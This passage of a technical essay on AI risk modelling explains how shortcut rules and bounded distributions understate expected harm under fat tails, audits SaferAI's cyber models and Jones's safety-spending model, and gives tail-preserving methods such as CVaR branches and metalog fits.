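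The shape of a tail carries over best from historical data when AI changes who can cause a harm but not how the harm spreads. A pathogen made with AI's help would still pass from person to person, and governments would still respond. But it might be more contagious or deadlier than natural pathogens, so the historical tail index is only a starting point.

The historical frequency of events carries over much less well. Marani and colleagues found that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the centuries, while a single distribution described their intensity. A modeller can therefore take the shape of the intensity distribution from history and separately estimate how many more attempts AI would cause.

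The limits on past harms may not apply to future ones either. Switching off computers worked during NotPetya because some companies had time to do it. If AI shortens the time between the first victim and the thousandth, fewer companies will be able to react, and the tail will be fatter. Defenders can use AI too, so the tail could instead become thinner.

### Why the average of past losses is usually too low

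Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage and otherwise causes none. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. A 20-year record has an 82% chance of containing no disaster, which makes its average loss zero. In the other 18% of records, the average is at least $5 billion a year. Averaged over all possible records, the estimate is correct, but an analyst has only one record, and its average is probably too low.

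The same happens with fat tails, because most samples contain too few of the largest losses. According to *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024), the sample average fluctuates wildly when the tail index α is between 1 and 2, and keeps growing with more data when α is below 1. When α is 0.74, ten times as much data typically makes the average about 2.2 times as large.

A simple test is to remove the largest loss and recalculate the average. The Black Death accounts for 39% of the deaths in Cirillo and Taleb's list, and without it the average falls from 4.9 million to 3.0 million. If one event changes the average this much, the next very large event could change it just as much.

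### The ratio of P95 to the median

For a lognormal, σ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of P95 to the median, divided by 1.645. At a ratio of 5, σ is about 1 and extended Pearson–Tukey underestimates the mean by 1.5%. The underestimate grows to 6% at a ratio of 10 (σ = 1.4), 24% at a ratio of 27 (σ = 2), and 71% at a ratio of 139 (σ = 3).

P90 works too, with 1.28 in place of 1.645. In Cirillo and Taleb's list, P90 is 6.5 million deaths, which is 86 times the median. This gives a σ of 3.5, close to the 3.6 that Corral found by fitting the whole curve.

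A high ratio is a good reason to distrust the shortcuts, but a low ratio doesn't make them safe, because a Pareto distribution with a very fat tail can also have a low ratio. An analyst should trust a low ratio only if there is also a reason, based on how the harm happens, why much larger losses can't occur.

If the median is zero, as in the UK survey of breach costs, an analyst can use two higher percentiles instead. Between two points on a Pareto tail, α is the logarithm of the factor by which the exceedance probability falls, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the size rises. In that survey, the probability falls by a factor of 2.5 from P75 to P90 while the cost rises by a factor of 7.5, so α is 0.45. From P90 to P95 it is 0.71. Because α rises with size, as it did for epidemics, the costs may be closer to a lognormal than to a power law.

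### Disagreement between experts

Experts who each give a narrow range can still disagree widely with one another. Suppose each expert describes damage as a lognormal with a σ of 1, and their medians vary lognormally with a σ of 1.5. If the regulator weights the experts equally, the combined distribution has a σ of 1.8 and a mean 5.1 times its median. An analyst who used only the typical expert's curve would get a mean 1.65 times the median, about a third as much. Such disagreement is common for damage. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, experts' estimates of quantities varied much more than their estimates of probabilities.

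Katja Grace and colleagues found a similar difference between the median and the mean when they surveyed AI researchers in 2023. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, so expected harm is almost three times as large if a model uses the mean.

If the regulator has no reason to trust one researcher more than another, the mean is the right figure, because it weights each answer equally. The median would still be 5% even if everyone above it had answered 90%.

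The argument for the median is that some high answers may be careless. A respondent who has no idea may write 50%, and a few such answers raise the mean considerably. The regulator can recalculate the mean without the highest answers, and if that changes the decision, it is better to ask those researchers for their reasons than to discard their answers.

### Why extreme percentiles are weaker evidence

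The rules that lose least under fat tails use P95 or P96, but experts judge these percentiles less well than P10 and P90. Hammond and Bickel cite 1980 studies by Selvidge and by Davidson and Cooper, which found that P1 and P99 are also less reliable than P10 and P90.

A small error in the expert's P95 is enough to remove the advantage of using a more extreme percentile. For a lognormal with a σ of 2, extended Pearson–Tukey underestimates the mean by much less than 30-40-30 does if every percentile is right. But if the expert's stated P95 is really the P93, a value about a quarter too low, the two rules give the same estimate. This comparison assumes that the expert's P90 is exactly right, which favours 30-40-30.

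Asking for P99 or P99.9 instead would rely on even weaker answers, and P99 separated the regulator's four distributions poorly.

### Asking experts about the tail

A better approach is to fix the size of the damage and ask for its probability. The regulator could ask the second panel, "In how many years out of 10,000 would damage exceed $10 billion?" and then repeat the question for $100 billion. The panel has already put the chance of exceeding $1 billion at 5%. These are the answers that each of the four tails would imply:

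| Tail above $1 billion | Chance of more than $10 billion in a year | Chance of more than $100 billion in a year | Average damage in years above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | $2.1 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1 in 630 | 1 in 20,000 | $3 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 3,200 | $11 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.05 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 2,500 | $21 billion |

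The probabilities differ by a factor of nine at $10 billion and by a factor of about 1,000 at $100 billion. An expert who can't tell 1 in 2,500 from 1 in 3,200 may still have good reasons to think that a $100 billion year is much more likely than 1 in 2.5 million. The answers also give α, by the same calculation as for the UK survey, but they barely distinguish an α of 1.1 from one of 1.05, even though the mean is 70% higher at 1.05.

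Those two tails differ in the last column. The regulator can ask, "If damage does exceed $1 billion in a year, how large would it be on average?" Years below $1 billion contribute $159 million to the mean, and the worst 5% of years contribute 0.05 times the answer. If the answer is more than about $8.8 billion, the mean exceeds the $600 million that justifies the rule.

Experts may find it hard to estimate the average damage in years above $1 billion, because people asked for an average may think of a typical case. With an α of 1.1, half of those years stay below $1.9 billion, while the average is $11 billion. The regulator should therefore ask both for this average and for how often damage exceeds a higher level, and compare the answers. If an expert says that damage exceeds $10 billion in 1 year out of 250 but averages only $3 billion in the years above $1 billion, the answers imply different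 tails and the expert should reconsider them. The regulator should also ask for the largest possible loss and why nothing larger could happen, because the mean depends heavily on that limit when α is close to or below 1.

Some experts will find it hard to attach a probability to an abstract sum of money. Carpenter and colleagues suggest having one team write a detailed scenario of an AI catastrophe and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate its probability and cost. The two groups then repeat the process with new scenarios. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already does part of this by asking insurers to estimate their losses in specific scenarios. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta.

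The cost of a specific scenario is easier to estimate, but each scenario covers only a small part of the tail. The regulator has to add up many scenarios without counting the same event twice, and the total still leaves out catastrophes that nobody has imagined. The model Carpenter and colleagues use also assumes a finite average loss for each type of catastrophe, so the regulator still has to ask about the tail index and the largest possible loss.

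## Checking existing AI risk models for lost tails

A reviewer usually can't put new questions to the experts behind a published model. The documentation normally shows where the model stops counting large losses, though, and a few recalculations show how much that matters. The audit has three steps:

1. List every quantity that the model replaces with a few values, a set of bands or a distribution with a maximum. Include scenarios that the modellers left out, because leaving one out sets its harm to zero.
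2. Find the largest value each quantity can take and what that value stands for. It may be the worst possible outcome, a percentile such as P90, or the top of an expert's range for an average.
3. Move that value and recalculate. If the decision changes, the modellers need a reason for having stopped where they did.

The regulator's first tree, which used the 30-40-30 rule, does badly on this audit. Its largest value is the P90, $1.3 billion. The identity-check rule passes only if mean damage is above $600 million. With the other two branches unchanged, the tree's mean reaches $600 million when the high value rises to $1.86 billion, which is about P93 of the experts' lognormal. The decision therefore depends on whether "high" means P90 or P93, and nothing about cyberattacks favours either choice.

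The regulator's tree loses its tail through a textbook discretization. Published AI models can lose theirs in other ways.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a risk-modelling method in December 2025 and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the results. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

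For each of these factors, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They also state how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in their range. The analysts fit a curve to each expert's answers and sample from it in a Monte Carlo simulation, which avoids the errors of P10-P50-P90 weights and bracket medians because it uses neither.

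The curves have maximums. For probabilities the limit is real, because a probability can't exceed 1. For numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars of damage, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, whose mean is a weighted average, taken from project planning, of the minimum, the most likely value and the maximum. Project planners enter the most extreme values they can conceive of. SaferAI's analysts instead let the fitting procedure find the minimum and maximum that best match the expert's range. This avoids the planners' huge overestimates, but no expert states or defends the maximum.

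In a typical example, SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies estimates how many attacks one criminal group would attempt per year without AI, with a P5 of 75, a most likely value of 200 and a P95 of 500. A PERT distribution with those figures has a mean of about 262 and a maximum of about 750. That maximum is plausible because it amounts to about two attempts a day by a group of ten people.

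A limit on damage is harder to defend. The most skewed PERT distribution has its most likely value at its minimum, and its P95 is 45% of the way from its minimum to its maximum. If the quantity can't be negative, the maximum of a PERT distribution is therefore at most 2.2 times its P95. In the second panel's estimate for the regulator, where P95 is $1 billion, damage follows a Pareto tail with an α of 1.1 and exceeds 35 times P95, or $35 billion, in one year out of a thousand.

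Fitting a PERT distribution to that panel's estimate gives a maximum of about $2.2 billion and a mean of about $375 million, if the analyst takes the most likely value from the lognormal. This mean is 41% higher than the lognormal's $266 million but about half the $709 million that the Pareto tail implies. The PERT shape can therefore overstate or understate a mean, depending on the tail it replaces. Nearly all of the $375 million comes from the maximum, so if the experts doubled their P95, the estimated mean would almost double. The mean of a strongly skewed PERT distribution depends mostly on the highest plausible value, which experts judge least well.

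Murray and colleagues chose bounded distributions partly because the bounds rule out impossible estimates. That reason is sound for the number of attackers. For damage, the analyst should at least report the fitted maximum beside the result, so that readers can judge whether a larger loss is impossible.

### Uncertainty about an average and variation in outcomes

The PERT distributions describe experts' uncertainty about the average damage per attack, not how damage varies from one attack to the next.

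Suppose everyone knows that 99 of every 100 successful attacks cost $1 million and the other one costs $1 billion. The average cost is about $11 million, and nobody is uncertain about it, although one attack can cost a thousand times as much as another. Now suppose every attack costs the same, but experts think that cost is equally likely to be $1 million or $21 million. The expected cost is again $11 million, but all of the uncertainty is now about the average.

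SaferAI's ranges cover only uncertainty about the average. For example, SaferAI instructs its simulated experts to give an interval that reflects confidence in the estimate, not variance within a population. In principle, if the experts' ranges for the average are right, the mean of the simulation is the right expected harm, no matter how fat the tail of harm from single attacks is.

The experts have to include the rare billion-dollar attack in their average before they answer. A record of 100 attacks has a 37% chance of containing no such attack. An expert who studied such a record might estimate an average of $1 million and a highest plausible value of $2 million. Those estimates omit about nine tenths of the harm, and more simulation runs can't recover it.

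Murray and colleagues expect "a likely underestimation of the total risk in the case of fat-tailed distributions" and recommend modelling tail risks separately. The report on the nine models adds that damage per attack is the factor most likely to have a fat tail, and that extreme events are hard to estimate by intuition.

The distinction also changes what the results mean. Murray and colleagues give the probability that annual cyber damage exceeds some amount as an example of a useful output, but their simulation gives the probability that *average* annual damage exceeds that amount. If experts know that a hazard has a 10% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, the average is exactly $1 billion a year, so the simulation would put the chance of exceeding $2 billion at zero. The real chance of exceeding $2 billion in any given year is 10%. A regulator with a legal threshold of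 $2 billion a year who mistook the first probability for the second would miss this risk entirely.

A simulation with two loops, one for uncertainty about the average and one for variation around it, would give both answers. Murray and colleagues list this as an extension they left out to keep the method simple.

### What the cyber models found about uncertainty

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect on ransomware attacks against small companies. For the other eight risk models, SaferAI used five simulated experts, each a copy of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as a particular kind of specialist.

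The human experts' estimates gave a highly skewed distribution of total risk, with a mean above the 75th percentile. A lognormal has a mean that high only if its σ is more than 1.35, so this distribution is well outside the range of shapes on which decision analysts tested the shortcut rules. An analyst who reported only the median, or even the middle half of the simulated values, would leave out the mean.

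The tail of the human estimates also became heavier as the assumed AI became more capable, which is reasonable because nobody has yet observed what attackers can do with an AI system that solves every task in a hard benchmark. The simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human estimates of AI's effect on total risk were more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

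It isn't clear which group is closer to the truth, but eight of the nine models rely on the group that gave lower quantities and narrower ranges. SaferAI says its results for total risk may therefore be too low.

In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, total risk appeared to fall when attackers used the best AI available in late 2025. This was partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools would slow skilled attackers down, and partly because they replaced wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrow, symmetric ones, which lowered the mean.

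An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the damage per attack without AI has a minimum of $5 million, a most likely value of $10 million and a maximum of $100 million. The PERT mean is $24 million. With AI, an estimator raises the most likely value to $12 million but gives a range of only $6 million to $30 million. The mean falls 42% to $14 million, even though the estimator believes a typical attack has become worse. A reviewer can catch this by checking that the ranges with and without AI have similar relative widths, or that the difference is explained.

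The simulation does protect the tail in one way, by taking all the factors in each run from a single expert. Suppose one expert thinks that each of the four factors is 1 and another thinks that each is 3. Using whole sets of answers gives an average product of 41, while mixing them at random gives 16. The averages differ because all four factors are high in half the runs when each expert's answers stay together, but in only 1 of 16 runs when they are mixed.

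This keeps the link between one expert's opinions but doesn't capture links in the world. For example, Murray and colleagues note that their models leave out the possibility that more people will attempt an attack when it is more likely to succeed.

### Scenarios and capabilities beyond the models' range

SaferAI's models also cover only certain scenarios and certain levels of AI capability. The analysts kept nine of the 560 combinations of attacker, target and method that their categories allow, favouring attacks that have been common in the past and removing those that seemed unrealistic. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out new kinds of attack, such as an AI agent that uses self-spreading software against autonomous vehicles. They argue that novel scenarios are probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

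That defence works if "small" refers to expected harm, but not if it refers to the number of attacks. In the example of 99 cheap attacks and one that costs $1 billion, the expensive attack is 1% of the attacks but causes 91% of the damage. To test the choice, an analyst could add one novel scenario with a guessed probability and cost, then find how likely it would have to be to double the total expected harm. Leaving the scenario out is much harder to defend if that probability is one in a million per year than if it is one in five.

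SaferAI makes only one quantity discrete, which is AI capability. Experts estimate the factors for about five capability levels, each defined by the hardest benchmark task that the AI can solve. At the top level, the AI solves the hardest task in the sample. The benchmark can't distinguish between two systems that both solve everything in it, even if one is far more dangerous. Moving from the best AI of late 2025 to the top level raised the estimated total risk significantly, so the estimates don't show risk leveling off there. Analysts will probably need a harder benchmark once AI systems reach the top of this one.

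### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates the share of GDP that a country should spend each year to make human extinction from AI less likely. The model has a single possible extinction event, which either happens or doesn't at the end of a period of several years. Spending lowers its probability, with diminishing returns, and the benefit is the value of the lives saved among people now alive.

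The baseline uses a single value for each input. The risk is 1% over ten years, and unlimited spending could halve it. Spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction, lowering the risk to 0.75%. An average American's remaining life is valued at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. With these values, the best spending share is 15.8% of GDP a year.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with each input drawn from a uniform distribution, in which every value between two limits is equally likely. When the risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33.1% of runs. When the risk ranged from 0 to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best share was zero in only 12.8% of runs. Jones presented the same figures in August 2025, and a January Stanford article (Gilson, 2026) still gives an average of slightly more than 8%.

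The baseline is about twice the simulated average, although the baseline risk of 1% is exactly the average of the range from 0 to 2%. This is the opposite of the regulator's case, where the central estimate of damage was far below the mean. Jones doesn't explain the difference, but the results from changing one input at a time do:

| Input | Low value and best share | Baseline share | High value and best share | Average of low and high |
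|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | 0%: 0% | 15.8% | 2%: 23.2% | 11.6% |
| Part of the risk that spending can remove | 0.2: 5.9% | 15.8% | 0.8: 20.8% | 13.4% |
| Effectiveness of spending | 0.2: 7.2% | 15.8% | 0.8: 12.5% | 9.9% |
| Value of a life | $5 million: 8.3% | 15.8% | $15 million: 20.2% | 14.3% |

In every row, the low value reduces spending by more than the high value raises it. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best spending share by 7.4 points, while removing the risk lowers it by the full 15.8. Each extra dollar of safety spending achieves less than the one before and costs more in lost consumption, so the best share rises more and more slowly as the danger grows. More effective spending can even lower the share, because a smaller budget then achieves most of the risk reduction. Averaging over a range of inputs therefore gives a smaller share than using the central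 values.

The removable risk is also a product of two inputs, the total risk and the fraction of it that spending can remove. When both vary uniformly, the product is below its baseline value in about 60% of runs. Expected damage from cyberattacks, by contrast, rises in proportion to the size of the damage without leveling off.

The audit found no textbook discretization in Jones's model. Using one would have done little harm, because any rule with equal outer weights gives the exact mean of a uniform distribution. The important choice is the 2% upper limit on the risk. Jones cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. Their answers covered 100 years rather than Jones's decade or so, but they still make 2% look low. Raising the limit to 10% makes the average share 2.6 times as large.

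The upper limit may matter even more than that, because the model's totals are hard to reconcile. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and removes two thirds of the removable risk. Yet Jones estimates that people would pay only 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all of it. The totals seem to conflict because the model compares the value of a life, measured in years of consumption, with the cost of only one of the ten years of spending. In the paper's introduction, Jones does spread the cost, dividing a willingness to pay of about one year's GDP over two decades to get 5% a year.

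Counting all ten years of cost changes optimal spending in the baseline from 15.8% of GDP to zero, because the first dollar spent then buys only about 42 cents of benefit. Spending becomes worthwhile when the extinction risk passes about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the optimal amount is 8.3% of GDP. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the model recommends no spending for any risk between 0 and 2%, but it recommends some for about three quarters of the range from 0 to 10%. The upper limit set on the risk can therefore determine whether the model recommends any spending at all. Jones's broader conclusion that large spending can be justified still holds for someone who accepts the researchers' higher risk estimates, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1%.

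In the model, either everyone dies or nobody does, so the severity of the disaster is discrete too. A 5% chance of an AI disaster that kills one person in ten gives each person the same average chance of death as a 0.5% extinction risk, but the model leaves it out. This omission lowers the recommended spending, whatever the units.

### Severity bands

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues borrow a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries, in which assessors trace the paths that lead to an accident and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. For AI they recommend bands that can span a factor of ten, because historical data are too scarce for precise probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, the severity levels run from marginal to globally catastrophic. The likelihood of a scenario is the probability that an AI system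 has the capability, times the probability that someone misuses it, times the probability that harm follows.

Severity bands resemble the brackets used in decision analysis, but they divide outcomes by the size of the harm rather than by probability. The largest disasters therefore have their own row, and an assessor has to consider them instead of giving the worst 20% or 25% of outcomes a single value, as often happens with brackets.

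Calculating expected harm from bands requires choosing one number for each band. For a band from $1 billion to $10 billion, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is $3.2 billion. If the harm follows a Pareto distribution with an α between 0.5 and 1.5, the average within the band is between $2.1 billion and $3.2 billion. The logarithmic midpoint is therefore at most about 50% too high, which is a small error for this subject.

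The top band needs separate treatment if it has no upper limit. Suppose it starts at $100 billion and an assessor continues the pattern by using $320 billion. With an α of 1.1, the average harm in that band is $1.1 trillion, so the assessor's figure omits 71% of it. The assessor can fix this by stating the largest harm considered possible and calculating the average up to that limit, as with any other tail.

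Errors within the bands also compound. The formula multiplies three probabilities, and expected harm multiplies the result by a severity. If each of the four values sits in a tenfold band, the true product can be up to 100 times larger or smaller than the product of the midpoints. Midpoints also give too low a mean, even without a fat tail. If an assessor thinks every value in a band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the average is 24% above the midpoint, so using midpoints for all four factors understates expected harm by 57%. Bands are therefore good for ranking hazards that differ by factors of thousands, but a cost-benefit test decided by a factor of two or three needs the averages.

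### Counting "at least 10% of people die" as exactly 10%

Forecasters often estimate the chance that a disaster exceeds some threshold size, because the question has a clear answer. An analyst who needs expected deaths may then treat every disaster in that tail as if it were exactly the threshold size.

Suppose forecasters give a 2% chance that AI causes a disaster in which at least 10% of people die, and a 0.5% chance that it causes extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, assuming the disaster kills exactly 10% gives 0.02 × 800 million, or 16 million expected deaths. But extinction alone contributes 0.005 × 8 billion, or 40 million. The remaining 1.5% chance adds at least 12 million, for a total of at least 52 million. The first calculation leaves out more than two thirds of the expected deaths because it ignores the extinction forecast.

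Deaths can't exceed 100% of the population, so with this error the true figure is at most ten times the one from the 10% threshold. Dollar losses have no such limit, so counting "more than $1 billion" as exactly $1 billion can understate them by a factor of hundreds.

A lower bound on deaths is sometimes enough to justify a measure. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the lives their package would save implies 181.5 million American deaths in a catastrophe, a little over half the population. The package passes the cost-benefit test at that figure, and the benefit would be almost twice as large if everyone died. If a measure fails at the lower bound, though, the analyst doesn't yet know whether it would pass with the full tail included.

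### Company frameworks and official guidance

The leading AI companies mostly avoid these calculations. According to Murray and colleagues, the companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what an AI system can do, attach safeguards to each threshold and test whether a system has crossed it. The companies don't estimate expected harm, so they have no average that could omit a tail. Without these estimates, the frameworks also can't show whether a safeguard is worth its cost, or whether the harm beyond a threshold is ten times or ten thousand times the harm at it.

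Aviation regulators go further and set a limit on the risk itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. This works for aircraft because the damage from losing one plane has a known maximum. Under a limit on the frequency of AI disasters, a disaster just over the threshold would count the same as a far larger one, as it does under California's billion-dollar definition of catastrophic risk.

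If a regulator instead set a limit on expected harm, as SaferAI hopes its models will make possible, a lost tail would make the limit too lax. Suppose the limit is $500 million a year and the true expected harm from a system is $700 million. A model that loses 40% of the mean would give an estimate of $420 million, and the system would pass.

Government guidance on cost-benefit analysis recommends a fuller treatment of uncertainty. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, now back in force in the US, agencies should present a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more. The UK Treasury's Green Book, the manual for judging public spending, has long recommended switching values, which show how far an input would have to move to change the decision. The regulator's $1.86 billion is a switching value for the high branch.

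Neither requirement guarantees that an analyst will look beyond P90. A formal uncertainty analysis can use distributions with a low maximum, and a switching value helps only if someone asks whether the input could plausibly go that high. The American requirement can also exempt rules that need it. The identity-check rule costs $300 million a year and has an expected benefit of $370 million even with the full lognormal tail, so it falls below the $1 billion threshold. The regulator could therefore submit the three-branch tree without the formal analysis that would have exposed the problem.

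## Choosing a method that keeps the tail

The regulator can repair its damage estimate without a full formal analysis. The work goes in this order, and the analyst can stop as soon as the decision is clear:

1. Apply a shortcut rule to every uncertain quantity.
2. Raise the high value of any quantity that might have a fat tail, and see whether the decision changes.
3. If it does, give that tail its own branch, set at the average loss in the tail.
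4. If the final loss isn't proportional to the quantity, or if several quantities rise together, fit a full curve and simulate, with extra draws from the tail.
5. Report the result under several assumptions about the tail.

This example uses the second panel's estimate, with a P5 of $10 million, a median of $100 million and a P95 of $1 billion. The identity-check rule passes if mean damage is above $600 million.

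### Screening with a shortcut

Hammond and Bickel recommend shortcuts as a first approximation. The analyst then varies one input at a time to see which ones affect the result, and spends further effort only on those. This saves a lot of work in a model with a dozen inputs.

The usual version of this test moves each input from its low value to its high value, here from $10 million to $1 billion. It can't detect a fat tail, because all four distributions that fit the panel's percentiles have the same low and high values. To detect one, the analyst has to set the high value above P95.

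Doubling the high value to $2 billion isn't enough, because extended Pearson–Tukey then gives a mean of $435 million and the rule still fails. The mean reaches $600 million only when the high value is $2.9 billion. To give the true mean, the shortcut would need a high value of $1.1 billion for the lognormal tail, $1.3 billion for an α of 1.5, $3.5 billion for an α of 1.1 and $6.2 billion for an α of 1.05. Trying values up to about six times P95 therefore covers all four tails.

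The screen is often enough to decide whether a rule passes. If the rule cost $100 million a year, it would pass with any mean above $200 million. The shortcut already gives $250 million, and the mean would be $209 million even if no year could cost more than $1 billion. If the rule cost $700 million, it would fail even with the high value at $6.2 billion. At the actual cost of $300 million, the rule passes for some values in the range and fails for others, so the analyst has to model the tail.

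### A separate branch for the tail

The simplest repair splits the distribution at P95 and gives the worst 5% of years their own branch:

1. Give the part above P95 a probability of 0.05 and the rest a probability of 0.95.
2. Find the average damage above P95. For a Pareto tail, multiply P95 by α/(α − 1). With an α of 1.1 the multiplier is 11, so the average is 110 in units of $100 million, or $11 billion.
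3. Find the average damage below P95. For a lognormal with a σ of 1.4, it is 1.67, or $167 million.
4. Weight the two averages: 0.95 × 1.67 + 0.05 × 110 = 7.1.

Mean damage is therefore about $709 million, and the rule passes. Extended Pearson–Tukey gives 2.5, or $250 million.

Financial analysts call the average loss beyond a percentile the conditional value at risk (CVaR), or superquantile. In *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018) derive CVaR formulas for about ten distribution families, including the lognormal, Pareto and Weibull, so analysts rarely have to integrate anything.

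If α is 1 or less, the analyst also needs an upper limit on the loss. When losses above a limit c are counted as c, the average for a tail that starts at h is h + h/(α − 1) × [1 − (h/c)^(α − 1)]. With a limit of $1 trillion, the average for the tail branch falls from $11 billion to $6.0 billion if α is 1.1. The formula also works for α below 1, and gives $15.9 billion if α is 0.8.

A decision tree usually needs more than two branches. Splitting the lower 95% into three brackets and using their means gives this tree:

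| Branch | Average damage | Probability | Damage × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | $20 million | 0.25 | $5 million |
| Middle half | $115 million | 0.50 | $57 million |
| P75 to P95 | $483 million | 0.20 | $97 million |
| Above P95 | $11,000 million | 0.05 | $550 million |
| Expected value | | | $709 million |

Each weight is the real probability of its branch, so the tree is easier to explain than one that puts a weight of 0.185 on P95. The analyst still has to label the last branch as the worst 5% of years, which average $11 billion in damage. Calling it "a 5% chance of $11 billion" would be wrong, because damage exceeds $1 billion in one year out of 20 but exceeds $11 billion in only one year out of 280.

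The branch also keeps the mean right when the model multiplies damage by other independent factors.

The method depends entirely on the tail average, which the analyst has to get from an expert, a tail index or records of large losses. It also gives wrong results when the model applies a nonlinear function, such as a cap, to the loss before averaging. Suppose a compensation fund pays for damage up to $5 billion a year. For the worst 5% of years, the tree sets damage at $11 billion, so the fund pays the full $5 billion. Under the Pareto tail, most of those years cost less than $5 billion, and the average payment is only $2.5 billion.

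Splitting the tail further fixes most of this problem. With branches for $1 billion to $10 billion, $10 billion to $100 billion, and everything above $100 billion, the average damages in those branches are $2.5 billion, $25 billion and $1.1 trillion, and the tree gives an average payment of $2.7 billion. A tail branch for every tenfold range of damage is a reasonable default whenever a cap, a fixed cost or a threshold comes later in the model.

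### Bracket means

The tree above is a bracket-mean discretization with an unusually narrow top bracket. The standard version, with brackets of 25%, 50% and 25%, has the same mean of $709 million. Its top branch gives damage of $2.6 billion a probability of 0.25, although damage exceeds that in only one year out of 57. The narrow bracket requires one more branch but separates ordinary bad years from disasters.

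Neither version works with the usual method of balancing areas on a chart by eye. With an α of 1.1 and no upper limit, half of the tail's contribution to the mean comes from years with more than $1 trillion of damage. A chart that reached that far would squeeze everything below P95 into the first thousandth of its width, so the analyst has to calculate the top mean from a formula.

### Gaussian quadrature and adjusted weights

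Hammond and Bickel suggest Gaussian quadrature as the other way to refine an important quantity. It is useful when a model squares or cubes an input, but it represents a fat tail with strange values.

Take the first panel's lognormal, with a median of $100 million and a σ of 2. In units of the median, its first three moments are e², e⁸ and e¹⁸, or 7.39, 2,981 and about 65.7 million. The two-point version gives these values:

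- 7.26, with a weight of 0.999994
- about 22,400, with a weight of about 6 in a million

One branch of the tree is a near-certain $726 million in damage, and the other is $2.2 trillion. The tree's mean, $739 million, is exactly right. But $726 million is around the 84th percentile, so the near-certain branch is worse than most years. In the tree, the chance of more than $1 billion in damage is 6 in a million, while the true chance is 12.5%. A regulator could use this tree for the cost-benefit test, but it would be useless as a set of scenarios and dangerous for checking a legal threshold.

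For a Pareto tail with an α of 1.1, the method works only if the analyst sets an upper limit. With a limit of $1 trillion on the second panel's damage, the two-point version has a high value near $710 billion, with a weight of about 1 in 9,000. The limit largely determines that value because it determines the second and third moments.

Quadrature is therefore best for quantities with a known, thin-tailed distribution in a model that is too slow to run many times.

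Tanaka and Toda's reweighting method always produces positive weights, but the target mean has to lie between the smallest and largest values the analyst chose. With Pearson–Tukey's three values and a target of $709 million, it raises the weight on P95 from 0.185 to 0.68, so the tree would show a billion-dollar year about two times out of three. With an α of 1.05, the target is $1.21 billion, which no weights can reach because it is above P95. The analyst would first have to add a value in the tail, and then the separate branch is simpler.

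### Fitting a curve to the percentiles

Some models need a full probability distribution, either to run simulations or to calculate exceedance probabilities. Analysts commonly fit a normal or lognormal distribution to the expert's percentiles. These distributions have only two parameters, so they generally can't match three percentiles exactly, and the fit may differ from what the expert said.

Decision analysts have developed families of probability distributions that take the percentiles as parameters, so they match the percentiles exactly. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025) review these families in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. Two of the families matter most here.

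**The metalog.** Tom Keelin published this family in 2016. It starts from the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, and adds terms that bend it. With three terms, the value at cumulative probability p is

a₁ + a₂ ln(p/(1 − p)) + a₃ (p − 0.5) ln(p/(1 − p)).

Each percentile gives one linear equation, so three percentiles fix the three coefficients. For a quantity that can't be negative, the analyst fits the curve to its logarithm. For the second panel:

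1. In units of $100 million, the percentiles are 0.1, 1 and 10, and their logarithms are −2.30, 0 and 2.30.
2. At P5, P50 and P95, ln(p/(1 − p)) is −2.94, 0 and 2.94.
3. The median gives a₁ = 0. The other two equations give a₃ = 0 and a₂ = 0.782.
4. Damage at probability p is therefore (p/(1 − p)) to the power 0.782.

Far into the tail, the chance of exceeding x falls as x to the power −1/0.782, so the fitted curve has a power-law tail with an index of 1.28. The panel did not give a tail index. This one comes from the distribution family used for the fit.

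*Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* (Hadlock and Bickel, 2017) introduces the J-QPD, a family of distributions that matches stated limits and any three percentiles placed symmetrically around the median, such as P10, P50 and P90, without a fitting step. The version with a minimum and no maximum has a lognormal tail. For the second panel, this version is exactly the lognormal with a σ of 1.4.

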